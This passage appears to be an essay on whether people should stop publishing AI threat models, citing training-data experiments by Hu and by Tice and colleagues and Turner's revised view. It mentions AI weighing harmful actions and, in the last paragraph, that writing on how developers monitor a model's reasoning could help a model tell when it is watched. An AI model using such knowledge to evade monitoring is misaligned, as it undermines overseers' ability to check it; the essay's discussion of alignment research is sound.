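*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned, based on the experiment by Hu and colleagues, that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make AI more likely to go wrong in those ways. If that risk were serious, it would be a reason for people who warn about AI to say less and for optimists to say more.

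The later experiments give little support to either conclusion. Text that improves a model is written to train it. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents that hardly anyone will read and added them directly to the training data. A developer who wants to train a model on text about trustworthy AI can do the same without asking a chief executive to sound more optimistic in public. A speech would reach voters and ministers immediately, but it would add only a few hundred words to the trillions in a future model's training data.

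The good documents also differ from reassuring messages because many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. They have to describe the danger to show the right response. A statement that AI will be wonderful for everyone gives a model no example of how to act when its goals conflict with its instructions.

Tice and colleagues even used warnings about AI to create their documents about good AI behavior. They took their questions from AI safety writing, including AI 2027, and generated the documents to match. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues had not published AI 2027, Tice and colleagues would have had one fewer account of what a model needs to learn to refuse.

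Turner came to the same view after a reader of his essay prompted him. The reader agreed with the essay's claims but asked him to say that people should keep discussing the risks openly, because the place to intervene is in AI training rather than in human conversation. Turner at first thought this too defensive, but then added a notice saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no real difference among trillions of other tokens. Another reader argued that if raw internet text can produce dangerous models, people need to know this so that developers stop using it, and nobody can tell them without mentioning dangerous models.

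Secrecy makes more sense for some technical details. Tice and colleagues mention discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched. A company can keep such material out of its training data, and a researcher can ask websites to block the programs that collect text for training. Neither measure requires anyone to publicly understate how dangerous they think AI is.
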